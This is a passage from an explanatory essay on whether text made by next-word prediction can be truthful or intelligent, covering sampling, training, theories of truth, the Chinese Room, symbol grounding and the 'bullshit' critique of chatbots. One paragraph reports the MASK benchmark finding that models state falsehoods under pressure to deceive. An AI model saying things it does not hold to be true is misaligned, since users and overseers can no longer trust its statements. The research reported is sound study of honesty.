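# Can text produced by predicting the next word be truthful or intelligent?

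## How a model produces a sentence, and what calling it truthful or intelligent could mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a piece of writing, it calculates how probable each possible next word is. The software around it then picks a word, adds it to the end and runs the program again. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write their answers this way. Their answers include working software and sound explanations of tax law, but also references to articles that don't exist.

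Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether text produced by predicting the next word can be truthful or intelligent. Some hold that a procedure for finding likely words has nothing to do with truth, and that readers supply whatever meaning they find in the output. Others think no procedure could choose the right words so often without something that deserves to be called knowledge. They disagree partly about facts, such as what happens inside a trained model, but also largely about what the words mean. "Truthful" and "intelligent" each have several meanings, and a model may well fit one and not another.

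### From a prompt to a sentence

The program first cuts text into tokens, the units it reads and writes. Each token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Common English words are mostly single tokens. Rarer ones are split, and not always where a linguist would split them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Every token has an identifying number, and the model receives only these numbers. Developers fix the full list of tokens, called the vocabulary, before training starts. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and some current models have more than 200,000 (Pietsch, 2026, *Words as Difference Makers*).

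The model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose settings, called parameters, are learned in training. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how the network scores each token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. The network turns the text into a list of numbers for its last position, which can carry information from every earlier token. It then combines that list with a stored list for each token to produce that token's score. The stored lists don't change after training, but the list for the text changes with every new word, so "Canberra" can score high here and very low after "The capital of France is".

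A score can be any number, positive or negative. A formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature. Sampling favours the most likely tokens more when T is low and less when T is high. The probability of a token is proportional to exp(zᵢ / T), and dividing by the sum over all tokens makes the probabilities add up to one.

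In an invented example, only three tokens have any real chance of being chosen, with scores of 2.64 for Canberra, 1.61 for Sydney and 0 for Melbourne. At T = 1, the exponentials of these scores are about 14, 5 and 1, which total 20, so the probabilities are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Changing the temperature changes these probabilities as follows.

| Token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
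| Sydney | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Melbourne | under 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) defines temperature by raising each probability to the power 1/T and then rescaling so they sum to 1, which is a quick way to check these figures. At T = 0.5 this means squaring each probability, so Canberra's share is 0.49 out of a total of 0.555, or 0.88. At T = 2 it means taking square roots. As T falls towards zero, Canberra's probability approaches 1, and as T grows, the three probabilities become nearly equal.

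Temperature doesn't change the ranking of the tokens, though. If training had given "Sydney" the highest score, a low temperature would have produced "Sydney" more reliably. Lowering the temperature makes the output more consistent, but whether it also makes it more correct depends on which token the model ranks first.

The software then samples a token by generating a random number and choosing according to the probabilities, so at T = 1 about seven runs in ten give Canberra and one in four gives Sydney. It adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole computation. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), "all" has a probability of 0.44 of following "So long and thanks for". Once "all" has been added, "the" has a probability of 0.77 of coming next. The loop runs until the model produces a token that marks the end.

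Each prediction builds on the model's earlier output, including any mistakes, which matters a good deal for truth. If random sampling happens to produce "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the likely continuations will be ones that fit that sentence, perhaps a remark about the harbour.

According to Pietsch, text is more varied and more like human writing when the model sometimes picks a less probable token instead of always taking the top one. The least probable tokens tend to produce nonsense, however, so many systems exclude them. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach some threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, that set includes Canberra and Sydney but not Melbourne. The survey lists temperature sampling among the most common methods, but users cannot always adjust the temperature.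 OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, notes that setting a temperature has no effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

The word "random" also needs qualifying, because the numbers come from a deterministic generator. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a run repeats exactly if the model, text, generator state and numerical conditions are the same. Whether a sentence drawn this way can count as anybody's assertion is a separate question.

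### Training, and the system around the model

The parameters come from two broad stages of training. In the first and by far the largest, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge collection of books, websites and computer code. After each prediction, an optimisation procedure slightly adjusts the parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Pretraining alone produces a model that can answer questions. Jurafsky and Martin explain why with a prompt that asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with a cue for an answer. Pretraining text contains many questions followed by answers, so "Charles" is a likely next token, and "Darwin" is likely after that.

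In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) call a pretrained model a completion engine, good at continuing text plausibly but bad at following instructions or holding a conversation. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on examples of prompts with good responses, on human ratings of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), and on problems whose answers a computer can check. These stages reward different things.

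Many current assistants write out some reasoning before they answer, and Keller and Eisenmann report that this improves results on tasks that involve logic. Many can also search the web or run code. Hydari and Iqbal describe a loop in which software reads part of the model's output as a command, carries it out and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. An assistant with a search tool might answer the Australian question by writing a query, and a page that names Canberra would then be in the text when the model chose the decisive token. Similarly, when the model writes a function, the computer runs it, and if a test fails, the error message becomes part of the text that shapes the next attempt.

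So "next-word sampling" fairly describes one component, but it leaves out the search engine, the test and the error message. The model still produces every command by sampling tokens, and Hydari and Iqbal stress that one different token can lead to a different search and then a different result. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for a related mistake, which is to infer that a model only predicts tokens, and therefore cannot reason, because pretraining rewards next-token prediction. The training objective shaped the network, but we have to examine the network to find out what it does to meet that objective. Knowing that a model predicts the next word is not enough to settle whether it reasons or understands.

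### Four things that "truthful" can mean

People who ask whether a model is truthful may want any of four things. One is a true sentence, which describes things as they are. Another is a reliable source, which produces mostly true statements on a specified kind of question, whatever the reason. A third is an honest speaker, who says what she believes. The fourth is a truth-tracking process, whose statements would change if the facts were different.

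An example from Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, helps to pull these apart. Take the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A laboratory can arrive at it with a calibrated instrument, backed by logs and reference standards that would expose an error. A model with only text to go on can arrive at the same sentence because such numbers fit the genre. The conditions under which the sentence is true are identical. Stretch the case a little, and each kind of truthfulness turns up without the other three:

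- The text-only model writes 3.2 mg, and by luck the sample contains 3.2 mg. The sentence is true. The model's figures for other samples will mostly be wrong, no belief about the sample lies behind this one, and it would have been the same for a different sample.
- A clinic prints "No lead above the legal limit" on every form, in a district where 99 samples in 100 are clean. The forms are a reliable source. On the one contaminated sample the line is false, though, and nobody looked in the tube before printing it.
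- A new technician reads the wrong row of the printout every time and faithfully reports what she thinks she has found. She is honest. Her figures are usually wrong, and they depend on somebody else's sample.
- An instrument has slipped out of adjustment and reads exactly 1 mg too high. Every figure it gives is false, and it holds no opinions to be honest about, yet its readings rise and fall with the lead. It tracks.

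Some definitions of tracking are stricter or looser than this. Robert Nozick's 1981 definition is part of a theory of knowledge and specifies what a person would believe if the facts were different. Reynolds uses the term more modestly, for a pattern of support that lets us expect correct results to hold up in similar cases.

A model may be highly reliable about capital cities and still fail to track them. Its answer reflects what people wrote before training ended, including the corrections they made to one another. If the Australian government moved to Perth tomorrow, a model without search would go on producing "Canberra" until somebody retrained it, while one with search might produce "Perth" the same day. Reynolds's central distinction is between correction that a system inherits from the people who wrote its training text and correction that can still reach it today. Whether correction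 can still reach a system depends on the model and its tools together, which is one more reason to be careful about what "the model" refers to.

Honesty is hard to attribute to a model because it requires something like belief. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a truthful AI system, whose statements are true, from an honest one, which states only what it believes. It recommends holding AI systems to truthfulness, partly because one can check a statement against the world without deciding what it means for a machine to believe something. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) accepts the same limit. Honesty has no workable definition where researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a model takes to be true.

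For a system that does have beliefs, honesty and truth can coincide. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define an honest answer as the one that is most probable according to the agent's own picture of the world. They prove that, in suitable environments, an agent that is capable enough and well enough placed to guess correctly gives honest answers exactly when it gives true ones. An agent that does not meet those conditions can be honest and still wrong, as the technician was.

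In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure honesty and accuracy separately in real models. They asked each model a factual question several times in neutral terms and took a consistent answer as its belief. Then they gave the model a task that gave it a reason to state something false, such as writing a press statement for somebody with something to hide. They scored accuracy by comparing the neutral answer with the facts, and honesty by comparing the statement made under pressure with the neutral answer. Across 27 models, all now superseded, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and less honest (−0.60).

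The two scores measure different things. But Ren and colleagues acknowledge that "belief" means a stable answer given without pressure, so a sceptic can accept every number and still deny that the model believed anything. The experiment would then show that the model's outputs vary with the situation, which is still worth knowing, but not that the model was dishonest.

### What truth is, and why it mostly does not matter here

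All four senses depend on the word "true", whose meaning philosophers have long disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006), the correspondence theory holds that a belief is true if and only if it corresponds to a fact. The coherence theory holds that a belief is true because it belongs to a coherent set of beliefs, where coherence requires more than the absence of contradiction. The deflationary account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997), holds that truth has no hidden nature to discover. On this account, calling "Canberra is the capital of Australia" true is roughly the same as saying that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the word "true" is useful mainly in generalisations such as "everything she told me is true".

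Little in the dispute about language models depends on which of these theories of truth is right. Defenders of the older theories accept that "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true if and only if Canberra is the capital of Australia, but they think there is more to say about why. All sides can therefore agree that a model's answer is wrong if it produces "Sydney" instead. They disagree about whether the output means anything, whether any belief lies behind it, and whether it would have been different if the facts had been different.

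The coherence theory is about systems of beliefs, so anyone who uses it to argue that a model's sentences are true must first show that the model has beliefs. Because a model trained on text is rather good at fitting new sentences to old ones, the theory may seem more helpful than it is.

In debates about AI, a deflationist denies that mental descriptions of models are correct, and an inflationist accepts at least some of them. Neither position is related to the deflationary theory of truth, so a person can consistently be a deflationist about truth and an inflationist about models.

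### Intelligence, understanding and consciousness

"Intelligent" can describe what a system does or how it does it. If only results count, the case for calling models intelligent is already strong. Keller and Eisenmann note that models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that results are not enough. He imagined a machine that could keep up any conversation because a large team had stored a good reply to anything someone might say to it. Millière and Buckner, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, report a consensus among philosophers that such a machine would not be intelligent, because it only looks up replies. People who accept Block's point will want to know how a model works internally before they call it intelligent, even if its test scores are high.

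Understanding is narrower, and it also comes in two kinds. The first is knowing what words mean, such as what a capital is and that "Canberra" names a city. The second is knowing why things are so, such as that Australia built a new capital because Sydney and Melbourne each wanted to be the capital. A schoolchild can easily have the first kind without the second. Arguments about whether models learn meaning from text alone are about the first kind. The second is usually the issue when people argue about whether models can explain things or handle an unfamiliar problem.

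Consciousness is a separate matter, which concerns whether a system has any experience, or whether there is anything it is like to be that system. A machine might in principle prove theorems without being conscious, and an animal can feel pain without understanding language. Consciousness is relevant to truthfulness and intelligence only on the view, which some people hold, that real understanding requires experience.

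### Four views

Four views of language models have serious defenders. The first is that their output has no literal meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words need certain intentions to have a literal meaning and that models cannot plausibly have them, although readers can still get true beliefs, and even knowledge, from the output. The second is that models write without regard for truth. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tries to test this by measuring how closely a model's claims follow the facts available to it. The third is that models believe and understand some things, in a sense of those words that we already apply to people and animals. The fourth is that the usual question is about the wrong speaker, because the words belong to a character in whose voice the model writes, or to the many people whose writing it draws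 on.

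## The view that there is no meaning behind the words

If a model's output means nothing, it is neither true nor false, and it cannot show that the model understood anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the view that the output is meaningless, though they admit this sounds implausible because the output is so useful. The argument for this view begins with a thought experiment that predates language models.

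### The Chinese Room

In the 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. Suppose that in a story a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story never states this. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story.

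Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, tested that claim by imagining himself doing the program's job. He sits locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, which they call questions. He follows the rules and passes symbols back, which they call answers. Eventually the rules are so good, and he is so practised, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

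His target is "strong AI", the claim that running the right program is enough for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces the argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
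3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Searle also argues more generally that a program handles symbols by their form alone (syntax), that understanding requires knowing what they mean (semantics), and that no amount of syntax is enough for semantics. He holds that any meaning the output seems to have comes from the people who write the program and the people who read the results.

Schank's team wrote their rules by hand, whereas a language model gets its parameters from training. This makes no difference to Searle's argument, which allows the room to run any program. One version resembles a neural network: the man opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle holds that neither the man nor the pipes understand the correct answers they produce. He thinks machines can think, because brains are machines, and he leaves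 open whether other materials could do what brains do. He denies only that running a program is enough for thought.

The most common objection, the systems reply, holds that the man is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rule book, scratch paper and stores of symbols understands Chinese. Its supporters agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but they reject the second premise because he is only part of the system that runs the program. Searle answers by letting the man memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system is then inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese.

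David Cole and Ned Block think this would put two minds in one head. Cole points out that if people outside asked the room, in Chinese, how tall it is or what it had for breakfast, the answers would not describe Searle. If someone understands those answers, it isn't Searle, so his ignorance of Chinese cannot show that no one understands them.

Defenders of this reply must accept a mind that the man doing all the work cannot detect. They must also explain why his stomach, which can be described as processing information too, doesn't understand anything. But they only need to show that the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't settle whether the room understands it. They seem to be right about this, because no single neuron in an English speaker's head understands English, even though the speaker does.

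### The dictionary, the octopus and the parrot

In 1990 Stevan Harnad turned Searle's point into a general question, the symbol-grounding problem of how symbols can mean anything apart from the interpretations users give them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) retells his illustration, in which a person tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more symbols. To learn what any of them means, she must connect a symbol with something outside the language, such as a thing she can see or a person she can deal with.

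In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this view to language models with a thought experiment. Two people stranded on separate islands write to each other over an undersea cable. A brilliant octopus listens in, learns which words tend to follow which, and then starts answering in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander asks for help defending herself against a bear, the deception fails because the octopus has never had access to bears or anything else the words refer to. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, however large it becomes.

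A year later Bender and her co-authors gave the position its best-known name when they called a language model a "stochastic parrot", which joins pieces of language together according to probabilities, without any reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means involving chance, as sampling does. The description is about how the text is produced, so good output does not refute it, since a real parrot can also produce a true and useful sentence without meaning anything by it.

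The emergency is the weakest part of the octopus story. It predicts that the octopus will fail to give useful advice about the bear, which depends on how little the octopus has overheard. A current model has trained on vast amounts of writing by people who know about bears, and will readily produce usable advice. Bender and Koller could fairly reply that good advice assembled from other people's sentences still doesn't show that "bear" means anything to the model. But then they can no longer use the octopus's failure as evidence, and their argument becomes the same as Searle's, which assumes that the room always gives good answers.

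### Can words refer to things the system has never met?

In a 2022 survey that van Duijn and colleagues report, about half of researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Those who agreed must reject the idea that meaning requires contact with things, which they can do in several ways.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody has seen justice, a prime number or a quark, yet people use these words meaningfully. A model can learn relations between concepts from text. The word "and" looks like the easiest case. On this account, to mean "and" by a word is to be disposed to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of them from "A and B".

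Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical circuit can have the same pattern as "and", with an output that switches on only when both inputs are on, without making a claim. The pattern amounts to "and" only if the items it joins are already claims. Truth raises a further problem. Relations among words may settle what follows from "water boils at 100 °C", but whether the sentence is true depends on how water behaves. Anyone who locates meaning entirely in those relations still has to explain how the sentence is connected to water.

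David Chalmers questions a different part of the premise. Reynolds reports that Chalmers separates thought from sensory grounding, so that a system might think without senses. This position is easiest to accept for arithmetic, since numbers can't be seen or touched, and harder to accept for words like "red" and "wet". It also doesn't explain what connects a thought to its object if the senses don't.

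Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that "grounding" covers several relations that people tend to confuse. A person blind from birth can talk about the colour of the sky, so referring to a thing must be different from perceiving it, and a model might be able to refer to things without perceiving them. Coelho Mollo and Millière must then explain which kind of grounding matters for meaning and how a model acquires it. The answer may depend on the stage of training. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, holds that post-training leaves a model's grasp of meaning largely unchanged, and cites Coelho Mollo and Millière for the contrary view.

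The most developed reply comes from semantic externalism, the view that facts outside a speaker's head determine what her words refer to. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) describe Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, when in fact Gödel did. Lucy had never heard of Peano before, so her only belief about him is false. Yet when she repeats it to her maths teacher, she makes a meaningful but false claim about Peano. She can refer to him because she picked up the name from a community that uses it for him.

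Mandelkern and Linzen think a model can do the same. They reject Bender and Koller's premise that training text is mere form, arguing that it consists of "forms with particular histories of meaningful use". Grindrod develops a related idea in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), drawing on Gareth Evans and Ruth Millikan. Evans located part of a name's meaning in a community's naming practice, and Millikan explained the meaning of words through their history of reproduction.

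If externalists are right, a model's sentences can be true or false. But that would be almost no evidence that the model understands them, because on the externalist view a speaker can refer to something while knowing next to nothing about it, as Lucy does with Peano.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suggested in 2021 that a system's word can refer to the dominant causal source of the information associated with it, and that no intention is needed. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the name Muhammad, which millions of people share, to show that this account can pick out the wrong person. If the dominant source in the training text is the boxer Muhammad Ali, a model that tells another Muhammad his credit score will be referring to the boxer.

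### Do words need intentions behind them?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that Lucy refers to Peano, but they deny that the history of the word is enough to make it refer to him. Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, held that whoever picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as before. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated this objection and answer that the intention can be little more than an intention to be part of a linguistic community. They see no clear argument that models have even this intention, or that they can't have it.

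Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that speakers need far more specific intentions. In their main example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everybody else can see that it is the kind of bat used in sports. Her listeners naturally take her to mean that kind, which would make her remark true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye believe that most people would still call the remark false, because she meant the animal.

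Many words work this way, though less obviously. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a 130 cm five-year-old if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but false if she is comparing him with people in general. Intentions are also needed at a more basic level, because a string of letters has no meaning in itself and could belong to any number of possible languages. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English. Speakers can't make words mean whatever they like, so Sita could not use that sentence in Toronto to talk about a car. But she must somehow be following one set of conventions rather than another, even if she isn't aware of it. In the bat case, it is enough that a thought containing her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat".

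They argue that models have nothing that could play this part. Tokens often don't match units of meaning, so some information is lost before the text reaches the network. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in the numbers marks them as language. Because training rewards predicting tokens, any implicit beliefs a model has are about tokens. Sampling also differs from speech, because a person who hesitates between two phrasings is usually trying to express one thought, while the tokens a model samples from may lead to sentences that contradict each other.

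They also write that "bat" is encoded in the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat is meant. This is true only of the stored vector the network starts with. Older word-embedding models had only stored vectors, and Millière and Buckner note that these models used the same vector for "bank" whether it referred to rivers or finance. The transformer, the type of network behind current models, changes the vector according to the surrounding words. Schüle explains that "play" ends up with one representation in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play".

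Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that any set of vectors is open to infinitely many interpretations, but the same seems true of the firing patterns in Sita's brain. On their own account, an implicit belief about something consists of internal units that correspond to it and vary systematically with its properties. Researchers can look for such units in a network, and Ellie Pavlick argued in 2023 that studying a model's representations should settle the matter. So the claim that models lack the right inner states depends on what researchers find, and it is less secure than the claim that speakers need them.

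A model's output might instead get its meaning from the human writing it was trained on. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) compare models with photocopiers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful because Carson's text was, although the machine intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a model, unlike a copier, preserves only statistical patterns and not the author's meaning. They imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its writing had the same statistics as English writing, a model trained on it would learn the same parameters and produce the same output as one trained on English.

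The conclusion follows, but it is hard to see how the statistics could match. People write "boils" near "kettle" because water boils in kettles. A language with other meanings would have the same statistics only if the things it described were related to one another in the same way as the things our language describes.

To explain why the output seems meaningful, Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare it to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to spell out the sentence about the bat. A passer-by reads the trail automatically, even if she knows an ant made it. In effect, she pretends that a competent speaker produced it. They call what she finds "ersatz meaning".

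The pretence can be worthwhile. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the model produces "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." She takes "bat" to mean the animal, because that reading fits her question and is the one likely to teach her something, and she ends up with a true belief. This explains how readers can learn from text that has no meaning of its own, but not why the pretence succeeds so often with a model, when nobody would expect it to succeed twice with the ant.

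### Water boils at 100 °C at sea level

Suppose a user asks when water boils, and a model samples the sentence "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level". As an English sentence, it is approximately true. Weather shifts the boiling point at sea level by a few tenths of a degree, so the sentence is accurate enough for cooking but not for calibrating a precise thermometer. We could ask a teacher who said it how exact she meant to be, but with the model we can judge how exact the answer should be only from the user's question. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, there is nothing more to discover, because the model has stated nothing and the user has treated a string of characters as a true sentence.

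Mandelkern and Linzen would say that "water" in this output refers to water because the model got the word from people who used it that way, and that the sentence is true because of how water behaves. Piantadosi and Hill would ask what else the model does with the words, such as whether it also produces the conclusion that water boils below 100 °C on a high mountain. Searle could grant that the sentence is true and still insist that nothing in the machine understood it, just as the ink in a physics textbook doesn't understand physics.

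The model doesn't determine what the sentence means on any of these views. English speakers settled the meanings of "water" and "boils", and whether the sentence is true depends on how water behaves. The dispute is over whether the model's output already has those meanings or only gets them when a reader supplies them.

Even if a model means nothing by its sentences, anybody can check whether one is true when read as a competent English speaker would read it, and can count how many of the model's other sentences pass the same check. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves describe hallucinations as sentences that are false on their most natural interpretation. So if their argument succeeds, a model can still be a reliable source, and its output could even track the facts, but it could not be honest, because honesty requires a speaker who means something.

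### Cameras, tools and robots

The octopus had access only to messages on a cable, whereas many current models also take in images and sound, search the web and run code, and some control robots. An agent that writes a program and sees it fail, or deletes a file and can no longer open it, gets feedback from the world on its use of words such as "file" and "delete". Van Duijn and colleagues think this is the kind of connection to the world sceptics asked for, and that it weakens the premise of the octopus argument. They add that the feedback mostly reaches the model as more text, and that it changes the parameters only if developers use it for further training. As far as they know, nobody has tested whether acting in the world changes how a model represents the things its words are about.

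In 1980 Searle considered the objection that a robot could understand words. Most of us know what a hamburger is because we have seen or eaten one, so perhaps a computer with a camera, arms and legs could learn what the word means as a child does. Searle replied by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and goes on matching shapes. He also points out that people who make this objection concede that a program isn't enough without causal contact with the world. That concession matters little if the question is whether a model with a camera understands, rather than whether a program alone could. His reply also assumes that if the man inside doesn't understand, the robot doesn't either, which the systems reply disputes.

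In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, giving the system a camera adds more vectors, which are as open to interpretation as the ones it already had. They could no longer object that the system learns only from text, but they would still require it to have intentions.

We could settle the question of meaning and still not know whether a model can catch fresh errors, which Reynolds treats as a separate achievement. A model connected to a thermometer could report that a kettle in a mountain village boils at 96 °C, even if the sceptics are right that it means nothing by those words.

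## The view that models write without regard for truth

A second group of critics thinks that even if a model's sentences mean something, as Mandelkern and Linzen believe, their truth has nothing to do with why the model produced them. According to these critics, a model produces whatever sounds right. The best-known statement of this view is "ChatGPT is bullshit", a 2024 article by the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater. They use "bullshit" as a technical term, which they take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt.

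### Liars and bullshitters

In *On Bullshit* (2005, first published in 1986), Frankfurt distinguishes bullshit from lying. A liar has to keep track of the truth. A man who lies about how much money is in his pocket must think he knows how much is there, and he must pick a false figure that his listener will find believable. If he succeeds, he deceives her about both the money and what he believes.

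A Fourth of July orator who declares that God guided the Founding Fathers wants the audience to think he is a patriot. He isn't trying to give anyone false beliefs about American history, and he may never have asked himself whether his statements about it are true. According to Frankfurt, such a speaker hides only his purpose. The audience thinks he is describing the world, but he is choosing words for their effect.

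Since the orator isn't trying to avoid the truth, what he says may well be true. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which can be an exact copy of the real thing and is objectionable only because of how it was made. He still considers bullshit a greater enemy of truth than lying, because a liar pays attention to the facts, while a person who gets used to ignoring them may stop noticing them.

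Frankfurt is less clear about whether bullshit requires deception. He says the essence of bullshit is indifference to how things are, but he also writes that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive people about what he is doing. One of his examples fits only the first description. Fania Pascal, who had just had her tonsils out, told Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. He replied in disgust that she didn't know what such a dog feels like. Frankfurt thinks Wittgenstein objected that she wasn't even trying to get it right, but she was hardly trying to deceive him.

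### The argument of "ChatGPT is bullshit"

Hicks, Humphries and Slater deal with this by defining two kinds of bullshit. Bullshit is any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. It is hard bullshit if it is also meant to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, as the orator's is, and soft bullshit if it isn't, as in Pascal's case.

They first reject two other descriptions of a model's false statements, "lie" and "hallucination". A lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the hearer to believe, so a liar needs beliefs and intentions, which a model may not have. "Hallucination", the usual word in the industry, suggests that a process that normally works has broken down. Their Scientific American article, *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, gives the example of Macbeth, whose eyesight normally shows him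 what is in front of him but fails when he sees a dagger floating in the air. A model that invents a court case is working normally, because it picks likely tokens just as it does when it cites a real case.

Hicks and his co-authors think the word "hallucination" also does practical harm. It suggests that the obvious remedy is to connect models to real sources. They expect little from this, because a model would use the same prediction of likely text to write its database queries and summarize the results. They also worry that the word makes a program sound like a person, and that the people who build and use it will then escape blame for its errors.

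Their argument for soft bullshit is that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, then it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it has some, the intention that best fits its design is to write the kind of text a person would write, and such text need not be true. They note that a rock has no intention to convey truths either, and nobody would call a rock a bullshitter. They reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces sentences that look like claims about the world, and that its developers built it to make those sentences convincing.

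Hicks and his co-authors are more guarded about hard bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead. Sometimes the user has that intention. A student who hands in an essay by ChatGPT wants the teacher to think that an attentive person wrote it, and may not care whether it is accurate. Hicks and his co-authors also suggest that the program itself might intend to mislead. Its developers refined it by a process like artificial selection, and some philosophers hold that selection can give a thing goals. Alternatively, we could adopt Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Hicks and his co-authors think we will predict ChatGPT badly if we treat it as wanting to tell the truth, and better if we treat it as wanting to pass for an ordinary conversation partner. They admit that this argument depends on disputed views about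 minds.

### Why true answers count as well

The charge is about how a model produces its text, so it applies to a true statement like "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as much as to an invented court case. Hicks and his co-authors accept this, writing in Scientific American that ChatGPT is bullshitting "even when it says true things".

Frankfurt's comparison of bullshit with a counterfeit already suggests that the label can cover a model's true statements as well as its false ones. "ChatGPT is Bullshit" gives further reasons. The model chooses tokens in the same way whether the result is true or false, so a special word for the errors would wrongly suggest two processes. The paper also explains why a bullshitter would so often be right. People's writing is more accurate than chance, so true sentences tend to be likelier than false ones, and a program built only to produce likely text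 will produce many true sentences. Human bullshit usually contains some truth too, which helps make it convincing. The paper concludes that we should be wary of relying on any of the output, including the parts that turn out to be correct.

That conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. The clinic ignored the samples and printed the same line about lead on every form. Someone who knew how rarely the line was wrong could still sensibly rely on it for some purposes, though not for finding the contaminated sample. If a model works like the clinic, its answers will not change when a case is unusual, but it does not follow that many of them are false.

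The newsletter AI Snake Oil drew a more limited conclusion in December 2022, when ChatGPT was new. It called ChatGPT the greatest bullshitter ever, arguing that developers train language models to produce plausible text and that ChatGPT's training included no source of truth. It warned against using the program for education or health questions. But it said ChatGPT could be extremely useful where truth doesn't matter or where the user can easily check the answer, as when debugging a program.

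### Invented citations and useful reports

In a 2025 reply, Gunkel and Coghlan agree that models sometimes produce bullshit, but they think the word should describe bad output, whatever process it came from. Wyatt illustrates their point with two cases in *Output first*, a set of slides for a talk. In one, a philosopher asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on deflationary theories of truth and gets five that don't exist. In the other, he asks Claude to assess a draft as a tough referee for the journal *Mind* would, and the report identifies serious flaws that he had missed. Most people would call the list bullshit but not the report, yet the definition of soft bullshit covers both.

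Wyatt proposes a definition that separates them. A statement offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. This simplifies an account by Florian Cova, who imagines a waiter in Nice describing sardines in oil as "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence". An experienced diner could have roughly guessed the dish from this name, so the name does follow the facts, yet it still seems right to call it bullshit.

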